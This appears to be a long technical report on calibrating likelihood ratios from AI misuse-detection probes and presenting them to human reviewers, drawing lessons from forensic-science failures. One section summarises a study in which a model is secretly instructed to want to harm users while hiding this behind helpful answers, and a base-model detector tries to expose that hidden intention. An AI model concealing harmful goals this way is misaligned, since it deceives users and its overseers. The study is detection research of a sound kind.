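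The same thing can happen in the worked example. A developer who used only everyday requests as H2 cases got an LR of 540 at a score of 3, when the correct value for live traffic was 55. If they test the conversion on new everyday requests, the LR passes, because a score of 3 is 540 times as common among attack requests as among these. The Tippett plot looks right, and Cllr-cal is close to 0. Cllr is lower than it would be with the proper mix of requests, because everyday requests are easier to tell apart from attack requests. These results are accurate when all H2 cases are everyday requests, but not for live traffic.

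The standard practice of splitting one collection into a fitting half and a test half can't catch this error. Test cases that someone else collected, or a labelled random sample of live traffic, might catch it. But even a sample of a few thousand may miss rare kinds of H2 case.

### A log-likelihood ratio that was too large

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) shows how far off LRs can be even when a method calculates them directly. Amram gave a language model a secret instruction in its system prompt, such as to want to harm the user but hide this by being helpful. The model then answered everyday questions about honesty, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, and filters removed any answer that revealed the secret.

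The detector uses a base model, a language model not yet trained to act as an assistant, rather than an activation probe. The base model calculates the probability of each answer twice, once after a description of an assistant with the secret intention and once after a neutral description. The score is the difference between the two log probabilities. If the base model's probabilities matched those of the model under test, the score would equal the log LR without any conversion.

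Summed over 30 answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.94 for distinguishing the secretly harmful model from one with no secret instruction. GPT-4.1 reached only 0.48 when asked to tell the two models apart.

Amram then tested calibration by fitting a logistic regression to the labelled cases with the stated log LR as the input, a method that would also suit probes. A calibrated score should have a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, and a slope below 1 means the score overstates the evidence. Over eight comparisons, the slopes for single answers ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and were typically about 0.3. A stated log LR of 5 nats (natural-log units) corresponds to an LR of 148, but with a slope of 0.3 the calibrated value is about 1.5 nats, an LR of only 4.5.

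Adding up answers introduced a second error. For the secretly harmful model, the 30-answer totals had a slope of 0.19 and an offset of −2.13. A total of 5 nats is therefore worth 0.19 × 5 − 2.13, or about −1.2 nats, which is an LR of 0.3. An auditor who reported the total without correcting it would claim strong evidence of a secret intention when the evidence was moderately against one. Amram's error figures for these totals convert to a Cllr of about 3.1, three times the value for reporting nothing, despite the AUROC of 0.94.

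The base model was the cause, not the formula. When Amram used the model that had written the answers, with its real instructions, the slopes were between 0.9 and 1.4. The base model's probabilities only approximate that model's, and small errors accumulate over many words and answers.

Recalibration helped when the data came from the tested model and the same pair of hypotheses. Amram fitted a slope and an offset using the tested model's labelled answers to half of the questions, then applied them to the other half. For the secretly harmful model, this lowered Cllr from 3.1 to 0.50. Corrections fitted to another model's answers left slopes ranging from 0.1 to 8. A correction fitted to a different pair of hypotheses (whether a model secretly loved owls or eagles) gave a Cllr of 1.3 on the harmful model.

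Amram points out that even the successful correction was a best case, because the labelled answers came from the same model with the same secret instructions. A model that acquired a harmful goal in training might answer differently from one that was told to adopt it. An auditor who collected labelled answers by giving the first kind of model instructions could therefore have the wrong H1 cases, and testing on more of them would not reveal the error.

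## Presenting the result to a human reviewer

Reviewers can misinterpret a likelihood ratio (LR) even if it passes every calibration test. In forensic experiments, mostly with laypeople, participants could usually tell which hypothesis the evidence favoured, but few adjusted their beliefs by anything close to the stated ratio, and no wording has reliably fixed this. A probe's operator can avoid part of the problem because they often know the base rate and can combine it with the LR for the reviewer.

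### Five formats for one score

In the worked example, a score of 3 has an LR of 55. A report could present this in at least five ways:

| Format | What the reviewer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The score is 55 times more probable if H1 is true than if H2 is true | Readers may take 55 to 1 as the odds of H1 |
| Words | The score gives moderate support for H1 over H2 | Readers disagree about what "moderate" means |
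| False-positive rate | 1 in 740 H2 cases scores this high | It leaves out how often H1 cases do |
| Posterior probability | The probability of H1 is 5% | It holds for only one base rate |
| Table of posteriors | 5% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 36% at 1 in 100, 86% at 1 in 10 | The reader has to choose a row |

The false-positive rate can mislead reviewers because it resembles the random-match probability that DNA experts often report, which is the probability that an unrelated person's DNA would match the sample. With a clean sample from one person, the true source is certain to match, so a random-match probability of 1 in 1,000 is equivalent to an LR of 1,000. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, point out that this equivalence fails for continuous measurements that vary within a source, as in most branches of forensic science.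 It also fails for probe scores. Only 16% of H1 cases score 3 or more, so a reviewer who reads "1 in 740" like a DNA match will use an LR more than 13 times too large.

SWGDAM (2025), a working group of North American DNA laboratories that advises the FBI, allows a safer figure. It is based on the 1/k limit that Klomp uses to check calibration, which SWGDAM calls Turing's rule. For a score of 3, the report would state that at most 1 in 55 innocent requests produces evidence this strong. The limit is loose, since the real figure is 1 in 740, but a reader who mistakes it for the LR will still have the right number, 55.

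### Verbal scales

Many forensic laboratories translate the LR into words. The best-known European scale comes from a 2015 guideline by ENFSI, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. Here it is next to two others:

| LR | ENFSI: support for H1 over H2 | SWGDAM: support for H1 over H2 | Forensic Science Regulator: the findings are … if H1 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Weak | Limited | Slightly more probable (from about 3) |
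| 10–100 | Moderate | Limited | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Moderate | Much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Moderate | Very much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | Strong | No term given |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Very strong | No term given |

An LR of 55 is therefore "moderate support" on one scale and "limited support" on another. ENFSI also offers alternative wording in which "much more probable" means an LR of 1,000 to 10,000, ten times what the same phrase means on the Regulator's scale. The bands are conventions, so none is wrong, but a reviewer who sees only the phrase can't tell which range of LRs it refers to.

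All three bodies give the number priority over the word. ENFSI requires experts to choose the word from the LR, never the reverse, and to indicate at least the LR's order of magnitude. SWGDAM forbids reporting the word without the number. The Regulator calls it illogical to work back from a word to an LR. Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, add that words can't be combined with other evidence. A reviewer who is told only that a probe score gives "moderate support" therefore can't combine it with a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

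Experts who start with a verbal label can also choose one that is too strong. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* gives an example in which most examiners reported "strong support" that two photographs showed the same person. The calculated LR was about 27, which is only moderate support on the ENFSI scale above.

If an operator describes probe results in words, it should use the same verbal scale for all its probes. ENFSI considers it incorrect for a laboratory to have one scale for DNA and another for glass, and the same reasoning applies to a misuse probe and a deception probe whose reports go to the same reviewer.

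The Regulator also limits the precision of the reported number. With a good data set, experts should give two significant figures for an LR of 10 or more and one below that, so the worked example's 54.6 becomes 55. With structured but limited data, they should give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", along with the verbal scale. A developer with only 50 reference cases of each kind should probably report the result this way too, since the 90% interval at a score of 3 would run from 17 to 180.

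Low scores need clear wording too. SWGDAM allows laboratories to invert an LR below 1, so a score of −1, with an LR of 0.018, can be reported as "55 times more probable if H2 is true". It also tells laboratories not to label LRs near 1 "inconclusive", partly because that would hide weak evidence in a suspect's favour. A monitoring system that shows reviewers only alarming scores also hides evidence for H2, some of it much stronger than an LR near 1.

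### How people respond to likelihood ratios

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which participants saw numerical LRs, in some cases alongside other formats. The main measure is the effective likelihood ratio, which is the ratio a person actually applied:

effective LR = posterior odds ÷ prior odds

If someone starts at odds of 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 1 after reading the evidence, their effective likelihood ratio is 4, whatever number the expert gave.

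Most experiments found that people gave more weight to larger LRs, but the increase may be closer to a single step than a gradual rise. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested LRs of 5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Average posterior probabilities were similar for the lowest two and similar for the highest three, with a gap between the groups. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may switch from treating an LR as "weak" to treating it as "strong" somewhere between 100 and 450. If that is right, a reviewer would treat the LR of 55 in the worked example much like an LR of 5, although at a base rate of 1 in 10 the correct probabilities are 86% for an LR of 55 and 36% for an LR of 5.

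The effective LRs were nearly always too low. When participants saw an LR of 1 million, the median effective LR was often below 10. Random-match probabilities and verbal statements did no better, and no format was consistently the best. Bali and colleagues (2021) presented evidence with an LR of 100 in each of the three formats, and the median effective LR was below 10 every time. The effective LRs in one experiment may not have been too low, but its response scales were so inconsistent that the reviewers could not work out how they were calculated.

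The formats did differ in how often people got the direction wrong. Some participants took weak evidence for H1 as evidence against it, which psychologists call the weak-evidence effect. Martire and colleagues (2014) measured how often this happened:

| What participants saw | Share who showed the weak-evidence effect |
|---|---|
| "Weak or limited" support, in words only | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
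| The words, plus the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| A numerical LR | 13% |

This probably happens because people hear "weak support" as a polite way of saying the evidence is poor, and perhaps wonder why nobody found anything better. A reviewer could misread an alert labeled "weak support for misuse" the same way and close a case that deserved a second look. SWGDAM replaced "weak" with "limited" partly for this reason, but concedes that the change may not be enough. The experiment's label included both words, so there is little reason to expect the change to help much.

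Showing the whole scale halved the error, and both SWGDAM and the Regulator recommend doing so. Marquis and colleagues argue against it because they worry that verbal scales make the value of evidence seem relative to other cases, when an LR of 55 has the same value regardless of other cases. The experimental result seems the better guide here, though a number alone worked even better.

A numerical LR may make people more likely to transpose the conditional. Nance and Morris (2002) found signs of this error in 8% of participants who saw an LR of 25 and 2% of those who saw the equivalent random-match probability. Rates were much higher in experiments that asked people to judge written versions of the fallacy. In one, 86% of people who had seen a numerical LR accepted at least one fallacious statement, compared with 26% of those who had seen words. In another, the figures were 93% and 84%.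 Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants agreed with any sentence that resembled the testimony, which would make these rates a poor measure of how people reason unprompted.

### Does an explanation help?

Thompson and colleagues (2025) used video testimony about a voice comparison to test whether people do better when someone explains what an LR is. The expert gave an LR of 30 or 3,000, and some participants also heard an explanation of how to use it. The results below exclude participants who started at odds of 1 and ended at odds equal to the LR, because that answer fits both correct updating and the fallacy.

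| | With explanation (232 people) | Without explanation (272 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Updated correctly | 7 (3.0%) | 2 (0.74%) |
| Transposed the conditional | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |

Both differences are in the hoped-for direction, but the first depends on nine people in total. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a benefit. Even if the effect is real, 97% of those who heard the explanation failed to update correctly.

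The explanation's first example used prior odds of 1, where the posterior odds equal the LR, so it may have taught people the mistake it was supposed to prevent. It also used an LR of 4 instead of the one in the testimony. Morrison and colleagues recommend explaining the LR given in the testimony, with prior odds well away from 1. An explanation for the worked example could start from prior odds of 1 to 999, multiply by the LR of 55, and arrive at posterior odds of about 1 to 18.

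Charts that convert priors to posteriors have not helped either. Nance and Morris gave some participants a chart for an LR of 25. Participants with the chart had median effective LRs between 4.1 and 5.4, compared with 4.5 to 9.0 for those without it. In a second experiment with a much larger LR, the median effective LR was 7.0 with or without the chart. These charts used probabilities, and Morrison and colleagues think odds would make the multiplication easier to see.

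This is evidence against giving a reviewer only a table of posteriors. However, the participants had to supply their own prior to use the chart, and they had no data to base it on. A probe report can mark the row that applies to ordinary traffic, though none of the 17 papers tested this.

### Low effective ratios are not always mistakes

Some of the apparent failure comes from how researchers measured it. Many experiments asked for probabilities between 0 and 100%. Someone who answers in whole numbers and avoids both ends can move at most from 1% to 99%, an effective LR of 9,801, so they cannot show that they used an LR of 1 million correctly. Thompson and Newman (2015) let participants choose from a scale whose steps were powers of ten, and the answers for DNA evidence came much closer to the correct ones. But participants may have picked a position on the scale without paying much attention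 to the numbers.

In seven of the papers, participants estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty, although the LR was only about the source of a trace. A juror could accept the LR and still doubt the defendant's guilt. For probes, the equivalent mistake would be to give reviewers an LR about the text of a request and then ask them whether the user is dangerous.

People may also have doubted the expert. In the Thompson and Newman experiment, participants gave the same LR more weight when it came from DNA than when it came from footwear marks. Thompson and colleagues found that people who thought better of the testimony had higher effective LRs. Such doubt could be reasonable. If there is a 1% chance that the laboratory mixed up its samples, the reported match is much weaker evidence than an LR of 1 million implies.

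Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show which format is best. They recommend that future experiments concentrate on numerical LRs, with words only as an addition, because verbal labels have no fixed meaning. None of the experiments in the 17 papers tested phrases such as "much more probable if H1 is true", which is the form of wording used throughout the Regulator's scale.

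### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

If it can be sensible to discount an expert's likelihood ratio (LR), Lund and Iyer may be right to object when courts simply multiply the prior odds by it. They first made this objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), which started a long dispute. They argued that Bayesian decision theory describes how one person should reason and does not cover an expert giving information to someone else. Bayes' rule connects a juror's own prior, LR and posterior, but it does not require the juror to adopt the expert's LR.

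The practical worry is that competent experts can disagree. A NIST news report describes two experts who reason correctly but report likelihood ratios of 50 and 500 for the same stain because they used different models and background knowledge. A juror with prior odds of 1 to 9 would arrive at a probability of 85% using the first ratio and 98% using the second.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) argued in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* that the objection was to a practice that doesn't exist. They wrote that everyone agrees a court should not accept an expert's LR without further consideration, and that courts often explore the basis for such numbers at length. They still regard the LR as the most informative summary, provided the expert explains how they constructed it.

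Lund and Iyer answered with quotations, such as Robertson and Vignaux's 1992 recommendation that experts tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Bernard Robertson also co-wrote the 2018 reply. Lund and Iyer accept that few people openly tell jurors to defer, but think the standard presentation has the same effect. They compare it to telling someone to have coffee, explaining that your job is to make coffee, handing them a cup and expecting them to make their own.

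Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in a commentary also titled *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, defended the LR with a mathematical argument from the statistician I. J. Good. Let x be the probability of the evidence if H1 is true and y its probability if H2 is true, and suppose that the value of the evidence depends only on these two numbers, so that it equals f(x, y). Now add an irrelevant fact, such as a coin landing heads, which has probability θ under both hypotheses. The probabilities of the combined evidence are θx and θy. An irrelevant fact can't change the value of the evidence, so

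f(θx, θy) = f(x, y)

for every θ. Only functions of x/y have this property. A fair coin halves x and y, which leaves their ratio unchanged but halves the difference between them. The value of evidence must therefore be some function of the LR.

This is a good argument for using LRs, but it only shows what anyone should do with x and y once they have them. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Lund and Iyer's question is whose x and y a juror should use.

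### What validation data adds

Lund and Iyer's later paper, *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024), illustrates what they would prefer with Alice, a juror, and Bert, an expert who declares that a fingerprint came from the suspect. Alice knows nothing about Bert's record but assumes that he has some skill, and she averages over every error rate compatible with that assumption. She concludes that Bert would declare a match with probability 8/15 if the print is the suspect's and 2/15 if it isn't, so his opinion has an LR of only 4 for her.

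Bert then shows Alice the results of a large test. Examiners had declared a match in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons in which the prints came from the same finger, and in 6 of 4,083 in which they didn't. Her LR for the same opinion rises to 358. With more data showing the same rates, it would approach 418, the ratio of the two rates.

Test data can also show that a seemingly neutral result is evidence for one side. In a study of cartridge cases, examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 1% of comparisons when the cases came from the same gun and 34% when they came from different guns. An "inconclusive" answer was therefore fairly strong evidence that the guns were different, with an LR of about 1/33 for the same gun.

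Reviewers of probe alerts can use the same method. Suppose the developer in the worked example tests the system on 1,000 new cases of each kind, and LRs between 25 and 100 occur for 170 H1 cases and 4 H2 cases. A reviewer who trusts only the test would put the LR for a result in that range at 170/4, or about 43. Because 4 is a small number, a more cautious reviewer might add one imaginary case to each count and get 171/5, or about 34. With 50 test cases of each kind, the counts would probably be about 8 and 0, and the cautious estimate would be only 9. The reported LR is 55 after either test, but a sceptical reviewer has good reason to give it much less weight after the smaller one.

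Both sides want the expert to disclose the data behind the number, so they disagree less in practice than their exchange suggests. Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist who co-wrote the 2018 reply, told NIST that transparency matters more than whether the LR is statistically pure. A probe report can easily include both the LR and the counts that support it.

### When the report can include a base rate

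Forensic experts normally report the likelihood ratio (LR) but not the posterior odds. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains that this is usually because the prior odds depend on other evidence, which is outside the expert's field.

That reason is much weaker for probes. A court hears one case with its own witnesses and history, so it has no obvious population to take a base rate from. An operator screens millions of similar requests. When an alert arrives and nobody knows anything else about the request, the base rate in that traffic is a sensible prior, and the operator can estimate it better than the reviewer can.

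*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes a search through a database of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired the shot. Even a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one of them gives posterior odds of only about 1 to 10 that it fired the shot. Someone who reported the likelihood ratio without the size of the search would leave out the most important fact. The same problem arises when a probe screens a million requests, so its operator should report the posterior probability and the base rate used to calculate it.

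The base rate is also an estimate. Suppose staff read a random sample of 5,000 requests and find 5 H1 cases. The estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 430. For a score of 3, the posterior probability could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Labeling errors also affect the estimated base rate, which doubles if staff wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 innocent requests as H1.

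The report should give the likelihood ratio first, then posteriors at several base rates, with the measured base rate clearly marked. A single posterior isn't enough because an incident team may start from a different prior.

### How alert reviewers differ from jurors

Participants in the forensic experiments usually read about one crime and gave one answer. A reviewer may handle hundreds of alerts from the same probe and learn how most of them turn out. That experience could make up for a poor grasp of LRs. But at a score of 3 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 18 in 19 alerts are false. A reviewer who has just closed 30 false alerts in a row may stop paying attention to the number, even when the next report comes with other grounds for suspicion.

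Training probably helps somewhat. Taroni and Aitken (1998) showed people excerpts from court transcripts, some of which contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Forensic-medicine students accepted the fallacious statements 69% of the time, forensic-science students 32% and criminal-justice professionals 15%. This suggests that the figures for laypeople may be too pessimistic for experienced reviewers, although the comparison was not a test of training and the statements used random-match probabilities.

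All 17 papers used traditional forensic evidence such as DNA, fingerprints, footwear marks and voices. None of them studied alerts from software, which people may trust more or less than a human expert. An operator can measure its own reviewers' effective LRs by giving each reviewer a short description of the traffic, asking for the odds that a request is H1, then showing the report and asking again. If a reviewer's odds move from 1:1,000 to 1:100, their effective LR is 10, so they are giving the report less weight than an LR of 55 warrants. Assigning report formats to reviewers at random would show which format works best.

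Morrison and colleagues recommend that participants in such experiments answer in odds, with no upper limit, and that the same people answer before and after seeing the LR. They also recommend asking participants what the answer would be if they applied Bayes' rule to the stated LR, which separates people who misunderstand the number from those who don't believe it. Finally, they recommend showing participants as little other information as possible. If reviewers read the whole conversation first, an LR of 55 may no longer be the right target. In the worked example, the correct LR is only 1.2 for a request that plainly comes from a security tester.

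### A sample report

Here is a report for the worked example. The details of the data and tests are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | The request scored 3.0 on the cyberattack probe. |
| Hypotheses | H1: the user asks for working code or step-by-step instructions for breaking into someone else's computer system. H2: the user asks for something else, including defensive security work, teaching and fiction about hacking. |
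| Strength of evidence | This score is about 55 times more probable if H1 is true than if H2 is true (90% interval: 38 to 79). On the ENFSI scale, which runs from weak (2–10) to extremely strong (over 1,000,000), this is moderate support for H1 over H2. |
| What this does not mean | The request is not 55 times more likely to be H1 than H2. The score alone doesn't even make H1 the likelier of the two. That also depends on how common such requests are and on any other evidence about this one. |
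| Probability of H1 | **Ordinary traffic, base rate 1 in 1,000: 5%, or about 1 in 19.** At a base rate of 1 in 100: 36%. At 1 in 10: 86%. Use a higher row only if you have other grounds for suspicion. The alert itself doesn't count. |
| Source of the base rate | Staff found 5 H1 cases in a random sample of 5,000 requests. Allowing for chance, the 5% could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. |
| Reference data | 500 H1 requests that security staff wrote, and 500 H2 requests from a random sample of live traffic. Two people labelled each request without seeing its score. |
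| Test results | On 1,000 new requests of each kind, Cllr was 0.51 (0 is perfect, 1 is uninformative). LRs between 25 and 100 occurred for 170 H1 requests and 4 H2 requests. |
| Limits | Only about 10 of the H2 reference requests involved security work, teaching or fiction. If this user does such work, the score may be almost worthless as evidence. Real attackers may write differently from security staff. The score is not evidence about whether the model complied or what the user intended. |
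| Changes | New information about the user or the request may change the hypotheses or the LR. Ask the probe team for a new evaluation. |

Most of this information is the same for every alert from the probe, so a reviewer needs to read it only once. Each alert could show the first five rows and link to the rest.

The fourth row adapts a caution that the Regulator asks experts to include in their reports. In the Regulator's version, the expert explains that the wider question depends on other evidence but does not answer it. The probe report can include an answer for ordinary traffic. This is probably the best protection against the transposed conditional, because a reviewer who sees "55 times" and "5%" together has an obvious reason to ask how both can be true.

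The report also avoids phrases that sound cautious but mention only one hypothesis. The Regulator warns against "consistent with", because findings may be equally consistent with the alternative, and against "this is what I would expect if" the prosecution were right. For example, "activity consistent with a cyberattack", a natural phrase for a security dashboard, would be true of all 468 requests per million that score about 3, and 444 of those are innocent.

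## Checking a report for overstatement: lessons from forensic evidence

Someone will eventually shorten even a careful probe report to one sentence for an incident ticket or safety summary, and that sentence may overstate the report's findings. Forensic experts overstated evidence in this way for decades. When the FBI reviewed its hair examiners' work, it found statements that went beyond the science in half of the written reports and 93% of the trial transcripts.

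### The FBI hair review

Until about 2000, FBI examiners often compared hairs under a microscope without testing their DNA. They checked more than 20 features, such as colour and pigment, and decided whether a hair from a crime scene was "consistent" with a sample of about 50 hairs from a suspect. Hairs from one person vary, and hairs from different people can look alike. Nobody knew how many other people's hair would also have been consistent, so nobody could calculate a likelihood ratio (LR).

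Between 2009 and 2012, DNA tests helped clear three men whom juries had convicted partly on testimony from three different FBI hair examiners. One of them was Santae Tribble, who was 17 when he went on trial for murder in 1980. As *Bad Hair* recounts, he had several alibi witnesses, but an FBI analyst testified about hairs from the killer's stocking mask. The prosecutor told the jury there was perhaps one chance in ten million that the hair was someone else's. DNA tests later showed that one of the 13 hairs came from a dog and that none were Tribble's.

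In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with two frequent critics, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The four organisations defined three kinds of erroneous statement:

| Error | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming one individual source | The hair has "a unique pattern" | Hairs from different people can look the same |
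| Inventing a statistical weight | "a high degree of probability that the hair comes from the defendant" | Nobody knew how common the features were |
| Citing past casework as proof | In 12 years and some 10,000 people, the examiner had only twice seen two people's hair that looked the same | The examiner had no record of all those hairs to compare |

The casework claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 10,000 people make about 50 million pairs, and an examiner could have compared most of them only from memory. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) points out that analysts can't memorise every hair they have examined, and that no database of hair profiles exists.

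The partners announced their first results in April 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). The FBI had reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. In 268 of them, an examiner's trial testimony had helped incriminate the defendant, and in 257 of those trials (96%) the testimony included at least one erroneous statement. Of 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants were sentenced to death, and the review found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed.

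### What the 96% means

The 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence. It doesn't measure how often the hair came from someone else or how often the defendant was innocent. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues note in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (2023) that a 96% rate of erroneous testimony could occur with any false-positive rate from 0% to 100%.

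Kaye (2015), in *Ultracrepidarianism in Forensic Science*, objected to headlines saying that the FBI had faked a whole science. He argued that a match between hairs can be at least slightly informative, and that the review's figure might not reliably measure overstatement. A 2002 FBI study supports the first point. DNA testing showed that 9 of 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a known person came from someone else. That is far too many errors to support a claim of identity, but the comparisons still have some value as evidence.

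Another objection, that the reviewers judged old testimony by a newer standard, is a weak defence of the examiners. In *Microscopic Hair Comparison and the Sociology of Science*, an article for the magazine Contexts, Simon Cole and Troy Duster write that no new experiment caused the change in standard. The FBI came to accept that examiners shouldn't describe the weight of a match without data, at a time when DNA had made hair comparison nearly obsolete. But a prominent hair researcher was already warning in 1976 against naming one person as the source, and in 1985 the FBI itself hosted a conference that discussed what examiners could justifiably say.

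### What the review has found since 2015

In 2018, the consultancy ABS Group gave updated figures in an analysis commissioned by the FBI. By then reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%) and 856 of 1,729 laboratory reports (50%). Invented statistical weights were the most common error in both. ABS Group mainly blamed insufficient leadership and overconfident laboratory managers.

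In one case, Cole and colleagues could compare an examiner's report with the testimony. In the report, the examiner wrote only that a hair "could have originated from" the victim. At trial, the examiner added that the hair had a unique pattern and, according to the prosecutor's summary, that two people were unlikely to have hair the examiner couldn't tell apart. Cole and colleagues think pressure to win at trial is the most plausible explanation for the gap between reports and testimony. However, testimony is longer, which gives more room for error, and many of the reports may come from cases that ended in guilty pleas.

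The FBI has never published a final report, the names of the cases or its coding rules. It also trained hundreds of state and local examiners. In 2013 an accreditation body encouraged their laboratories to review old cases but did not require it, according to the National Institute of Justice. Cole and colleagues know of no more than 17 states that started a review, and only Texas shared its data with them. In the Texas data, 25 of 58 transcripts (43%) contained errors.

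Cole and colleagues also studied 125 people who were convicted partly on hair evidence and later exonerated. Where state or local examiners linked a hair to the crime, their testimony was erroneous by the FBI's standard in only 39% of cases. In the other 61%, they used approved phrases such as "consistent with". The researchers conclude that the approved testimony was just as damaging.

Exonerations alone can't establish that, because the approved phrases may have been more common in all trials. If erroneous statements were especially likely to convict innocent people, they should be more common among exonerations than in ordinary cases. In a rough comparison using the Texas figures, the rates were 39% among exonerations and 43% in ordinary cases. The samples are small and from one state, so they support the conclusion only weakly. Still, the conclusion fits the Forensic Science Regulator's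 warning against "consistent with", a phrase that can mislead without being false.

### Brandon Mayfield: certainty and confirmation

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search of a database covering tens of millions of people returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two colleagues agreed.

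In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its conclusion, told a court that the identification was 100% certain and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed independent expert agreed with the FBI. That same day, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2006 that the two prints were unusually similar, which is to be expected when a computer picks the closest candidates from an enormous database. But the examiners had also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print, finding features in the blurred Madrid print that they had not seen before looking at his, and explaining away the differences. The FBI colleagues who checked the result knew the first examiner's conclusion.

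Screening a large volume of traffic with a probe also turns up innocent cases that look guilty. In the worked example, the highest score among a million innocent requests would typically be about 4.8, which has an LR of about 2,000. The LR is correct, but a search this large will nearly always find such a request. If the reviewer then reads the conversation knowing its score, they may see malice in an ambiguous phrase, much as the examiners saw new features in the print. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the score would provide a better check.

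### Sally Clark: multiplying and transposing

In 1999, a jury convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died in 1996 and 1998. At the trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of a cot death (a sudden infant death with no known cause) in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared that figure and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was 1 in 73 million.

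Squaring the figure assumes that the two deaths were independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so one cot death may well make another more probable. If the first death made a second ten times as probable, the probability of both would be 1 in 7.3 million.

Even if the figure of 1 in 73 million had been correct, jurors could easily have transposed the conditional and taken it as the probability that Clark was innocent. Two cot deaths in one family are extremely rare, but so are two infant murders. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about 9 to 1. On that estimate, the probability that Clark was innocent, before considering any medical evidence, was about 90%, which is tens of millions of times higher than 1 in 73 million.

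The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to an infection in one of the boys. The judges added that they would probably have allowed the appeal on the statistics too if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

### Two programs, one DNA sample

Two programs that have passed validation studies can also produce conflicting numbers. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a criminal case in which two programs analysed the same DNA mixture. STRmix gave an LR of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the mixture, while TrueAllele gave an LR of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million for the same hypothesis, depending on the reference population.

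The difference could matter a great deal. If other evidence had made it 99% probable that the defendant was a contributor, an LR of 24 would lower that probability only to about 80%, while an LR of 1.2 million would lower it to less than 1 in 10,000.

Thompson traced the gap to differences in modelling methods, thresholds for deciding which signals count as data, and estimates of the proportions in the mixture, and to an improvised rule that TrueAllele used at some points in the genome. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, disagreed in a published reply. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) said the rule came from a validation study and attributed the gap to the amount of data each program received. TrueAllele used 210 peaks in the DNA signal, while the laboratory's threshold left STRmix with 24.

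To support this, they reran STRmix with other thresholds:

| Minimum peak height | Peaks used | STRmix LR against the defendant being a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (used in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data gives more information, and that STRmix roughly agrees with TrueAllele once it has enough data. This is plausible, although the LR fell about sixfold between the last two rows as more peaks were included. But the table also supports Thompson's broader complaint that the results rest on contestable assumptions. One setting changed the LR by a factor of about nine million, and a reader who saw only "24" could not have known that.

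The case did not go to trial. According to Perlin and colleagues, the prosecutor dropped the more serious drug charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement. Thompson recommends validating such programs on samples from known people that closely resemble the evidence. A probe's developer can do the same. The developer can also rerun the probe with other reasonable settings, such as a different way of averaging over tokens or a different text-length limit, refitting the conversion each time. The report should disclose any large change in the LR.

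### What the 2009 and 2016 reports asked for

Two national reports called for better evidence behind such claims. In 2009 the US National Academies concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one individual consistently and with a high degree of certainty. They asked for research on accuracy and bias, standard terms for reports, and laboratories independent of the police. They also asked Congress to create a national institute of forensic science, but Congress never did. The Obama administration set up an advisory commission instead, and the Justice Department let it lapse in 2017.

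In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a stricter test. When a method relies on human judgement, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know. Experts should then tell the court the measured false-positive rate, along with an upper limit that allows for the size of the study. PCAST found fingerprint comparison valid by this standard, but its false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Neither firearms comparison, which had only one suitable study, nor hair comparison met the standard.

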